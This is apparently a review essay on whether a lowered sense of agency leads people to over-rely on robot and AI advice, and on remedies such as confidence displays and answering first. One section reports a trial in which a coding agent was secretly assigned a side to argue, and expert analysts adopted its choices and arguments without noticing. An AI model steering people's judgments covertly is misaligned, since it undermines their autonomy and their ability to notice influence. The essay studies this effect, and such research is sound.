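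It's also unclear which kind of agency is supposed to matter. Working with Bobby lowered people's control ratings but seemed to increase their intentional binding. The theory would predict that Bobby made people less careful if checking depends on how much control they *judge* themselves to have, but more careful if it depends on the automatic feeling that binding is supposed to measure. A researcher who measured both and reported whichever one predicted following the robot's advice would have two chances to confirm the theory.

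A low sense of agency could either increase or decrease reliance on a robot. A person who feels that the robot is taking over might try to regain some control by rejecting its next suggestion, while another might give up and accept it. If some people respond each way, the average effect could be close to zero even though low agency strongly affects what each person does.

### Does following make people feel less control?

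Over-reliance could also reduce the sense of agency. The best evidence for this comes from research on orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), volunteers earned money by pressing a key that either took money from another participant or gave them a painful electric shock. In some trials an experimenter ordered them to do it, and in others they chose freely.

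Caspar and colleagues found that the delay between an action and its result seemed longer to volunteers acting under orders, a finding that Akyüz and colleagues replicated. The volunteers' brains also responded less to the outcome. Caspar and colleagues conclude that obeying an order may feel closer to a passive movement than to a fully voluntary one.

If following an order weakens the sense of agency, following advice may too. But the order itself could have weakened the volunteers' sense of agency, whether or not they obeyed, because it took away their choice before they pressed anything. Testing this would require measuring the sense of agency in people who refused the order. If it were just as low, obedience couldn't be the cause.

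The delivery robot raises the same problem for advice. People felt pressure from the path it displayed, and that pressure might have lowered their sense of agency even if they took a different path.

A study by Pfister and colleagues, described in the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*, looks at following without an order to harm anyone. It worked like this:

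1. One person, the leader, presses a key whenever they like, and a tone follows.
2. The tone tells a second person, the follower, to press their own key.
3. On some trials, the follower's press produces another tone after a random delay.
4. Both people estimate the delays.

Leaders showed binding between their own press and the first tone, and between that tone and the follower's press. Followers showed neither. The review takes this to mean that leaders felt agency over both people's actions, while followers felt no agency even over their own actions.

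The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The delay between the first tone and the follower's press ends with the press, so only the last delay can measure how strongly followers connected their action to its effect. Leaders didn't show binding in the last delay either. That delay was random, and Haggard and colleagues found that random delays can reduce binding even when people act freely. The experiment also had no condition in which the follower chose when to press.

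Advice differs from an order or a starting signal because people can weigh it against what they already think. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument from a robot may feel that they have made a better decision and that it is still their own. Following a robot's advice might therefore weaken people's sense of agency when they feel pushed but not when they feel persuaded. This would reconcile several of the findings, but nobody has directly compared the two cases.

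Following the robot and feeling low agency could also reinforce each other from one trial to the next. Researchers could test this by measuring both on every trial and checking whether low felt control on one trial predicts following on the next, and vice versa. Players in the balloon game rated their control after every balloon, so those data could show whether they were more likely to leave the next balloon to Cozmo after a low rating.

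### Could something else cause both?

A third account is that difficulty, low confidence or reduced effort makes people follow the robot and also makes them feel less in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot gives wrong advice on 100 easy cubes and 100 hard ones:

| Cubes | Times people follow wrong advice | Average control rating, whether or not they follow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 10 | 6 |
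| 100 hard | 40 | 4 |

People who follow the robot on a hard cube feel exactly as much control as people who don't, and the same is true for easy cubes. But if a researcher pools all the cubes, the average control rating is 4.4 when people follow the robot and 5.2 when they don't. Low agency would then seem to go with over-reliance, when the hard cubes caused both.

The part of this account about following advice has good support from the drone experiments and the cube task, where uncertainty and difficulty made people easier to mislead. The part about agency is less certain. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that actions feel less controlled when they are harder to choose. If so, difficulty could also lower the sense of agency, but neither task measured how much control people felt.

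Reduced effort is harder to detect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied whether people loaf when they work with a robot, as they sometimes do in human teams. Participants searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was quite reliable and marked the defects it found, but it missed five.

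People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, so they missed about twice as many. Each time they missed one, they in effect accepted the robot's incorrect result that there was no defect. Yet they searched for about as long as people working alone, covered almost the whole board and said they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked at the board but paid less attention to what they saw.

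This could happen without any change in the sense of agency. Someone might feel fully in charge of the inspection and still expect to find nothing. The robot also left very few defects for its partner to find, and people tend to miss rare things even when they search alone. A fairer comparison would have the people who worked alone inspect boards with equally few defects. If they missed as many as the robot's partners did, neither loafing nor lost agency would be needed to explain the result.

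Of the three accounts, this one has the best evidence for why people follow machines that are wrong. It would also explain why someone who feels less in control could be easier to mislead, even if that feeling is not the cause.

### Following an AI agent without feeling led

The case hardest to reconcile with a simple link between low agency and following advice involves software rather than a robot. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

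Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what, evaluated an advisory programme for farms. The farming cooperative and its data were invented. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. The analysts had to make four decisions about methods, such as how to measure productivity, and each decision had two defensible options.

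A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

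On the four decisions about methods, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have done so about half the time. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most could accurately recall what they had decided. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

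Although the analysts often followed the agent, about half didn't feel that the work belonged to it. One would expect more of them to feel that it did if people followed machines mainly because they felt little agency. There should also have been more signs of a reduced sense of agency if following the agent lowered it as obeying orders seems to. The analysts who always took the agent's side were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, though confidence isn't the same as agency, and a comparison within a group of 50 could miss a modest difference.

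The finding that 52% of analysts felt the recommendation was their own is limited evidence. With 50 people, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below half. Every analyst also worked with an agent that took sides, so we don't know how many would have felt this way after working with a neutral one. If that figure were 80%, for example, the agent's influence would have weakened their sense of ownership.

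The two headline figures also concern different decisions. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time on methods, but the ownership rating was about the final recommendation. The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the recommendation, raising the chance of choosing the favoured option by 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069), compared with 72 points for methods. An analyst could let the agent choose the methods and still correctly feel that they had made the recommendation themselves.

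The agent still seems to have influenced the recommendation, mostly through the steps that led to it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, while guessing the more common recommendation every time would have been right 61% of the time. If so, people could have felt in charge of the last decision because it was the one they had really made, even though earlier choices had already made one outcome more likely.

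The timing may also explain why so few people felt led. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and Herdağdelen and colleagues suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet. Without an earlier opinion, it's hard to notice that someone has influenced you. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number mentioned in a discussion pulls later estimates towards it.

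Both options were reasonable, so none of this was over-reliance in the sense of following wrong advice. An analyst with no preference loses little by taking the agent's suggestion. The trial shows that people can defer a great deal without feeling that they have given up control of the result, but it can't show whether they would have felt the same or deferred as much if the agent had been wrong. The analysts were also new to the subject of farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know a field well might have had more opinions to defend.

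A robot might produce a different result, because people can easily absorb a written argument and repeat it as their own, whereas a robot that points at a door is visibly the source of the idea. But iCub's glances were much less noticeable than a spoken recommendation, and people might forget them just as easily.

### How many people a study would need

The simplest way to look for a link is to measure felt control and following in the same people and see whether they correlate. Such a study would have to be larger than most of those described so far, because errors in both scores would weaken the correlation:

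observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of agency score × reliability of following score)

Suppose the true correlation between low agency and over-reliance is 0.30. Control ratings averaged over many trials might have a reliability of 0.8. The over-reliance score would probably be less reliable, because it uses only trials with wrong advice, and a mostly accurate robot gives few of those. If its reliability is 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.19.

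The number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately:

people needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(*r*))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). The arctanh function converts the correlation to a scale where chance errors follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.19 becomes 0.192, so the study needs about 215 people.

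| Reliability of agency score | Reliability of following score | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1 (perfect) | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 134 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 215 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 695 |

The last row uses the reliability estimated earlier for a binding score based on Roselli and colleagues' clock task. A researcher could need nearly 700 people to detect a link with that task, compared with 215 using good control ratings.

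A study of 50 people would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the correlation of 0.19. With 29 people, the number in Baptista and colleagues' main analysis, the chance would be about one in six. Small studies that find no link are therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Increasing the number of wrong suggestions would make the following score more reliable. If ten give a reliability of 0.5, forty should raise it to about 0.8, and the study would then need only 134 people. But to keep the robot right 80% of the time, each person would have to go through 200 cubes instead of 50. Making the robot wrong more often would save time, but people might stop trusting it, which would leave less over-reliance to measure.

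### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Even a clear correlation wouldn't show whether a low sense of agency caused people to follow the robot's advice. To find out, researchers would have to change people's sense of agency while keeping the advice the same.

Researchers could lower people's agency by having a robot arm take over their movements, but an arm that moves smoothly by itself might also make the robot look more competent. People could then follow its advice more because they trusted it more. A safer method is to let some participants make choices about the task that don't affect the answers, and to make those choices for the rest.

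In a version of the cube task, half the participants could choose the order of the cubes and decide when iCub gives its suggestion. Each person in the other half would be paired with someone from the first and get the same order and timing, without any say in it. Both would then see the same cubes and hear the same suggestions, right 80% of the time, and the researchers would tell everyone how accurate the robot was. A trial would go like this:

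1. The person sees the bars, picks a bin and rates their confidence.
2. The robot suggests a bin.
3. The person can pay a point for a second look at the bars.
4. They give their final answer.
5. On some trials, they rate how much control they felt over the decision.

The first answer shows whether someone gave up a correct choice to follow the robot. The second look measures checking, which low agency supposedly reduces, leading to mistakes. Researchers should also count how often people give up a wrong first answer after good advice, because if having less choice makes people follow both good and bad advice more often, it could increase over-reliance and still improve their scores.

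To test whether following lowers agency, the robot could sound sure of itself on half the trials and hesitant on the other half, chosen at random so that its tone says nothing about whether it is right. As people give more weight to confident advisers, this should change how often they follow without taking away any choice. The three accounts predict different results:

| Account | Effect of having less choice | Effect of a confident robot |
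|---|---|---|
| Low agency causes following | Less felt control and more following | More following, but no change in felt control |
| Following lowers agency | Less felt control, but no change in following | More following and less felt control |
| Difficulty or low confidence causes both | Less felt control, but no change in following | More following, but no change in felt control |

Varying how hard the bars are to tell apart would test the third account. If it is right, harder cubes should lower felt control and increase following. More than one account could be right, and the results would then combine these patterns. Of the two changes, the confident tone is harder to interpret because a pushy voice might lower felt control even in people who ignore it. Comparing ratings from people who followed and people who refused would give some evidence of this, though those who refuse may differ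 in other ways.

The study would have to be large. If having less choice increased over-reliance by 0.3 standard deviations, the measured difference would be only about 0.21 on a following score with a reliability of 0.5, and detecting that would take roughly 350 people in each group.

A study to test this would also need some cubes on which the robot gives no suggestion. People who have no say in a task may get bored and stop trying, and a bored person could follow bad advice just as readily as one who no longer feels responsible. But boredom should also make people sort the cubes worse when the robot gives no suggestion. If the people with no say did as well as the other group on those cubes and checked less only when the robot had made a suggestion, it would be much more likely that losing the feeling of control had made them rely on the robot.

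## What helps people keep control and reject bad advice

A robot that makes people feel more in control doesn't necessarily help them notice its mistakes. Designers therefore have to treat preserving the feeling of control while a machine helps as a separate aim from appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Researchers have usually tested each remedy for only one of these aims.

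### Showing what the machine is about to do

People may feel less in control of an autopilot partly because they can't tell what it will do next. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a simulated aircraft while a display showed the system's next move. The word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a circle showed the direction the system had picked. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, these messages made people feel more in control. People also found the system more acceptable and performed better.

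The system still picked the direction, so the messages seem to have restored people's feeling of control without giving them more say in it. A likely reason is that people who know what is coming can predict the result, which fits the comparator model. But these benefits don't show whether people would have caught a bad choice by the autopilot.

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (Vantrepotte et al., 2022), people went left or right to avoid an obstacle, and on some trials a system chose for them. The system either displayed its confidence in each direction, from 0 to 100, or displayed no confidence figures. Seeing the figures strengthened people's sense of agency, made them more confident in the decision and improved their performance.

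Explanations have had mixed effects on how much control people feel they have. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, reports that they partly restored people's ratings of control in simulated autonomous driving, especially when they covered both the immediate manoeuvre and the overall goal. Explanations helped less when people had said what they wanted and the outcome was different.

In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions for an organisation with advice from an AI system. Those who got detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, against 3.84 for those who got very little explanation. The difference is only 0.19 standard deviations, and autonomy isn't quite the same as the sense of agency. Still, a long list of reasons might leave people feeling that they have nothing left to decide.

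### Does showing confidence improve choices?

A later experiment comes closest to testing both aims at once. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, analysed data from 34 people who worked with three systems. One was less accurate than the participants, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. A trial went like this:

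1. A cloud of dots drifts left or right among other dots that move at random.
2. The person presses an arrow key to avoid the cloud. On some trials they choose the key, and on others they have to press the one the system has chosen.
3. A sound follows, and they estimate the delay.
4. They rate their confidence and find out whether the choice was right.

On half the trials, the system showed its confidence in each direction. When people were free to choose, these figures were the only advice they got. They chose correctly 82% of the time with the figures and 79% without, but the improvement was significant only with the most accurate system.

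When the systems displayed their confidence, people underestimated the delay by 184 ms with the least accurate system and 121 ms with the most accurate one. If shorter estimates mean more agency, people felt most in control with the least accurate system, even though its confidence figures didn't reliably improve their choices. Averaged over the three systems, displaying confidence didn't significantly change the time estimates.

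Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that the confidence figures helped people see when a system was unreliable, so they put more effort into the task, which strengthened their sense of agency. But the estimates are hard to interpret. The experiment had no passive baseline, and without the confidence figures, people underestimated the delay more when the system chose (156 ms) than when they chose themselves (121 ms). One would expect the opposite if the estimates measured control over the decision.

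There is some evidence that the confidence figures helped people judge the systems. On hard trials with the figures, people agreed more with imposed choices at each step up in the system's accuracy. Without the figures, they only distinguished the best system from the worst. However, the figures also made people more satisfied with the least accurate system, even though they didn't reliably choose better with it. Vantrepotte and colleagues didn't count how often people followed wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether this satisfaction made them easier to mislead.

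### Waiting before helping

When a robot helps physically, the timing of its help can matter as much as the display. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tested 20 people without limb loss. Each controlled a virtual gripper with a shoulder harness, like those that control some prosthetic hands. When an object began to slip, they had to move their shoulder to stop it as quickly as possible. A robotic reflex also tightened the gripper, starting 0 to 600 ms after the slip began, and people could feel the force through the harness.

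After each set of 20 trials, participants answered four questions about agency, such as whether they had been in control of the gripper. Their ratings generally rose as the help came later, and among the assisted conditions the average ratings were highest at delays of 400 and 500 ms, just after the median reaction time of 380 ms. But participants felt less in control in every assisted condition than without help.

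Delaying the help also removed most of its benefit. Immediate help shortened the object's fall by 25 cm on average, while help after 500 ms shortened it by only 2.5 cm. As with shared autonomy, people felt least in control when the help improved their performance most. A designer might accept this tradeoff for a slipping glass, because catching it matters more than feeling responsible for the catch.

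Participants also thought that help after 600 ms had improved their performance, although it had made no significant difference. They may have been poor judges of when the help was useful. But Davis and colleagues studied only people's sense of control and their performance, not over-reliance. The reflex always tightened the gripper when the object was slipping, so people never had to resist a mistaken movement.

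### Paying people to be right

Another remedy is to give people a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer. Some had access to answers from a language model, which the researchers chose because it was almost always wrong about these details.

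In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments added money. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The fourth experiment had 843 people, and those playing for money saw a reminder of the stakes with every question. The results were:

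| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With money at stake, people requested the AI's answer for 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3. They also seem to have followed the AI's answers less when they saw them. In the fifth experiment, where those answers appeared automatically, money raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. The researchers inferred from this rise in accuracy that people followed the AI less, but didn't directly score whether people copied it.

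People who were paid for accuracy might instead have looked up the answers elsewhere, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether they did. But people without AI had the same reason to search, and paying them didn't make them more accurate in the fourth or fifth experiment. In the third, payment raised their share of correct answers from 28% to 33%, so searching may explain part of the gain there.

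The payments fell far short of solving the problem. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Judging by the table, people with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost 3 cents. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question. Larger payments might work better, but nobody has tested them on this task.

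Putting money at stake also did little to reduce the confidence of people with AI. In the third experiment, they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake and 74 when it was. People without AI rated theirs at 30 when no money was at stake.

Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show that payment helped people tell good advice from bad. Anyone who became more suspicious of all its answers would have done better. With an AI that was usually right, the same suspicion could make people reject good advice. The experiments also didn't measure how much control people felt, so it's unclear whether those who resisted the AI felt more in charge of their answers.

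### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before getting advice can compare the advice with it. They might also notice more easily that a robot has changed their mind. Many of the analysts in the farm trial lacked this advantage because the AI agent usually stated its preference first.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some evidence that people are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own first answer. In 206 cases, drawn from 27 people, the person gave an answer and the AI then gave a different one. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching by 42%. For example, if someone with the lowest confidence had a 50% chance of switching, someone with the highest would have about a 10% chance.

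Confidence helps people reject bad advice only if they have good reasons for it. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer will also be harder to correct. The analysis doesn't show that giving a first answer caused people to resist the advice, because everyone gave one. Confident people might have resisted just as much without stating a first answer.

Many experiments that use the judge-adviser framework, including the one in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), have the same problem. Researchers usually ask every participant for an answer before showing the advice. This gives them a good measure of reliance, but without a comparison group that skips the first answer, they can't test whether answering first reduces reliance.

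The robot experiments show that answering before the robot does is not enough to make people weigh its advice correctly. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, people answered first but still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. In Zonca and colleagues' distance task, people also answered first but gave the robot's advice too little weight. None of the robot studies cited here compared people who answered first with people who didn't.

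The cube task would be a good way to test whether choosing an answer before seeing the robot's advice helps people reject bad advice. Half the participants could pick a bin before iCub turned its head, while the rest only looked at the bars. Both groups would have the same time to think, so any difference in how often they followed iCub's gaze to the wrong bin would come from committing to an answer. Researchers could also ask whether people felt that the final choice was theirs.

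Guiding people to reflect may work better than just asking them for an answer. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate at predicting diabetes. The experiment tested people's choices but didn't measure how much control they felt.

### How more felt control could mean worse choices

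A display can make a decision feel easier without making it better. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes experiments in which people felt more in control of a key press when a cue too brief to notice had pointed to the same key. The proposed reason is that the cue made the action easier to choose. A robot's suggestion might also make people feel more in control by removing their hesitation, even if the suggestion is wrong.

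According to Vantrepotte and colleagues' 2023 article, people in the 2022 experiment felt more in control when they saw the system's confidence, but reported putting less control into the task themselves. That could be a sensible saving of effort if the system is accurate, but if it isn't, people might feel in charge while checking less.

Explanations can also mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters labelled items with different kinds of help from an AI system. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning had about 50% lower odds of answering correctly than unaided raters, and those who saw its judgement and confidence had about 30% lower odds than unaided raters.

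Raters who saw only the judgement didn't do significantly worse than unaided raters, but their performance may have dropped almost as much as that of raters who saw the confidence figure. So the case against showing reasons is stronger than the case against showing confidence. *The Transparency Paradox* also cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept AI recommendations, correct or not.

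A remedy can even improve the usual score for appropriate reliance while making over-reliance worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is right 80 times out of 100, and that an explanation makes people follow it more often without helping them spot its mistakes:

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Reject wrong advice | Appropriate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation (follow 60%) | 48 | 12 | 8 | 56 |
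| With explanation (follow 80%) | 64 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

The explanation adds 12 appropriate choices because most of the robot's advice is good, but it also leads people to follow four more wrong suggestions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when people saw only an AI's overall advice to 66.9% when they also got explanations and separate advice for each type of data. These additions changed how often people followed the AI, but didn't change how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes.

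None of the studies cited here has directly tested whether a remedy can raise people's sense of control without reducing over-reliance. A test would have to measure sense of control and count how often people follow wrong advice, with and without the remedy. Vantrepotte and colleagues' 2023 experiment used a suitable task, but its published results don't separate right advice from wrong.

*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes an experiment that could come closer, although the researchers were still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten cases with simulated AI advice. For the first five, the AI recommends one diagnosis. For the other five, participants see two competing diagnoses with an argument for each and choose between them. The researchers record accuracy and use a 22-item questionnaire to measure how far participants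 felt steered, whether the decisions felt like their own and how responsible they felt.

Everyone gets the single recommendations first, so practice or tiredness could also change the results, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Overall accuracy wouldn't be enough to detect over-reliance. They would need to check whether people given two diagnoses were less likely to choose the wrong one in the cases where the single recommendation was wrong.
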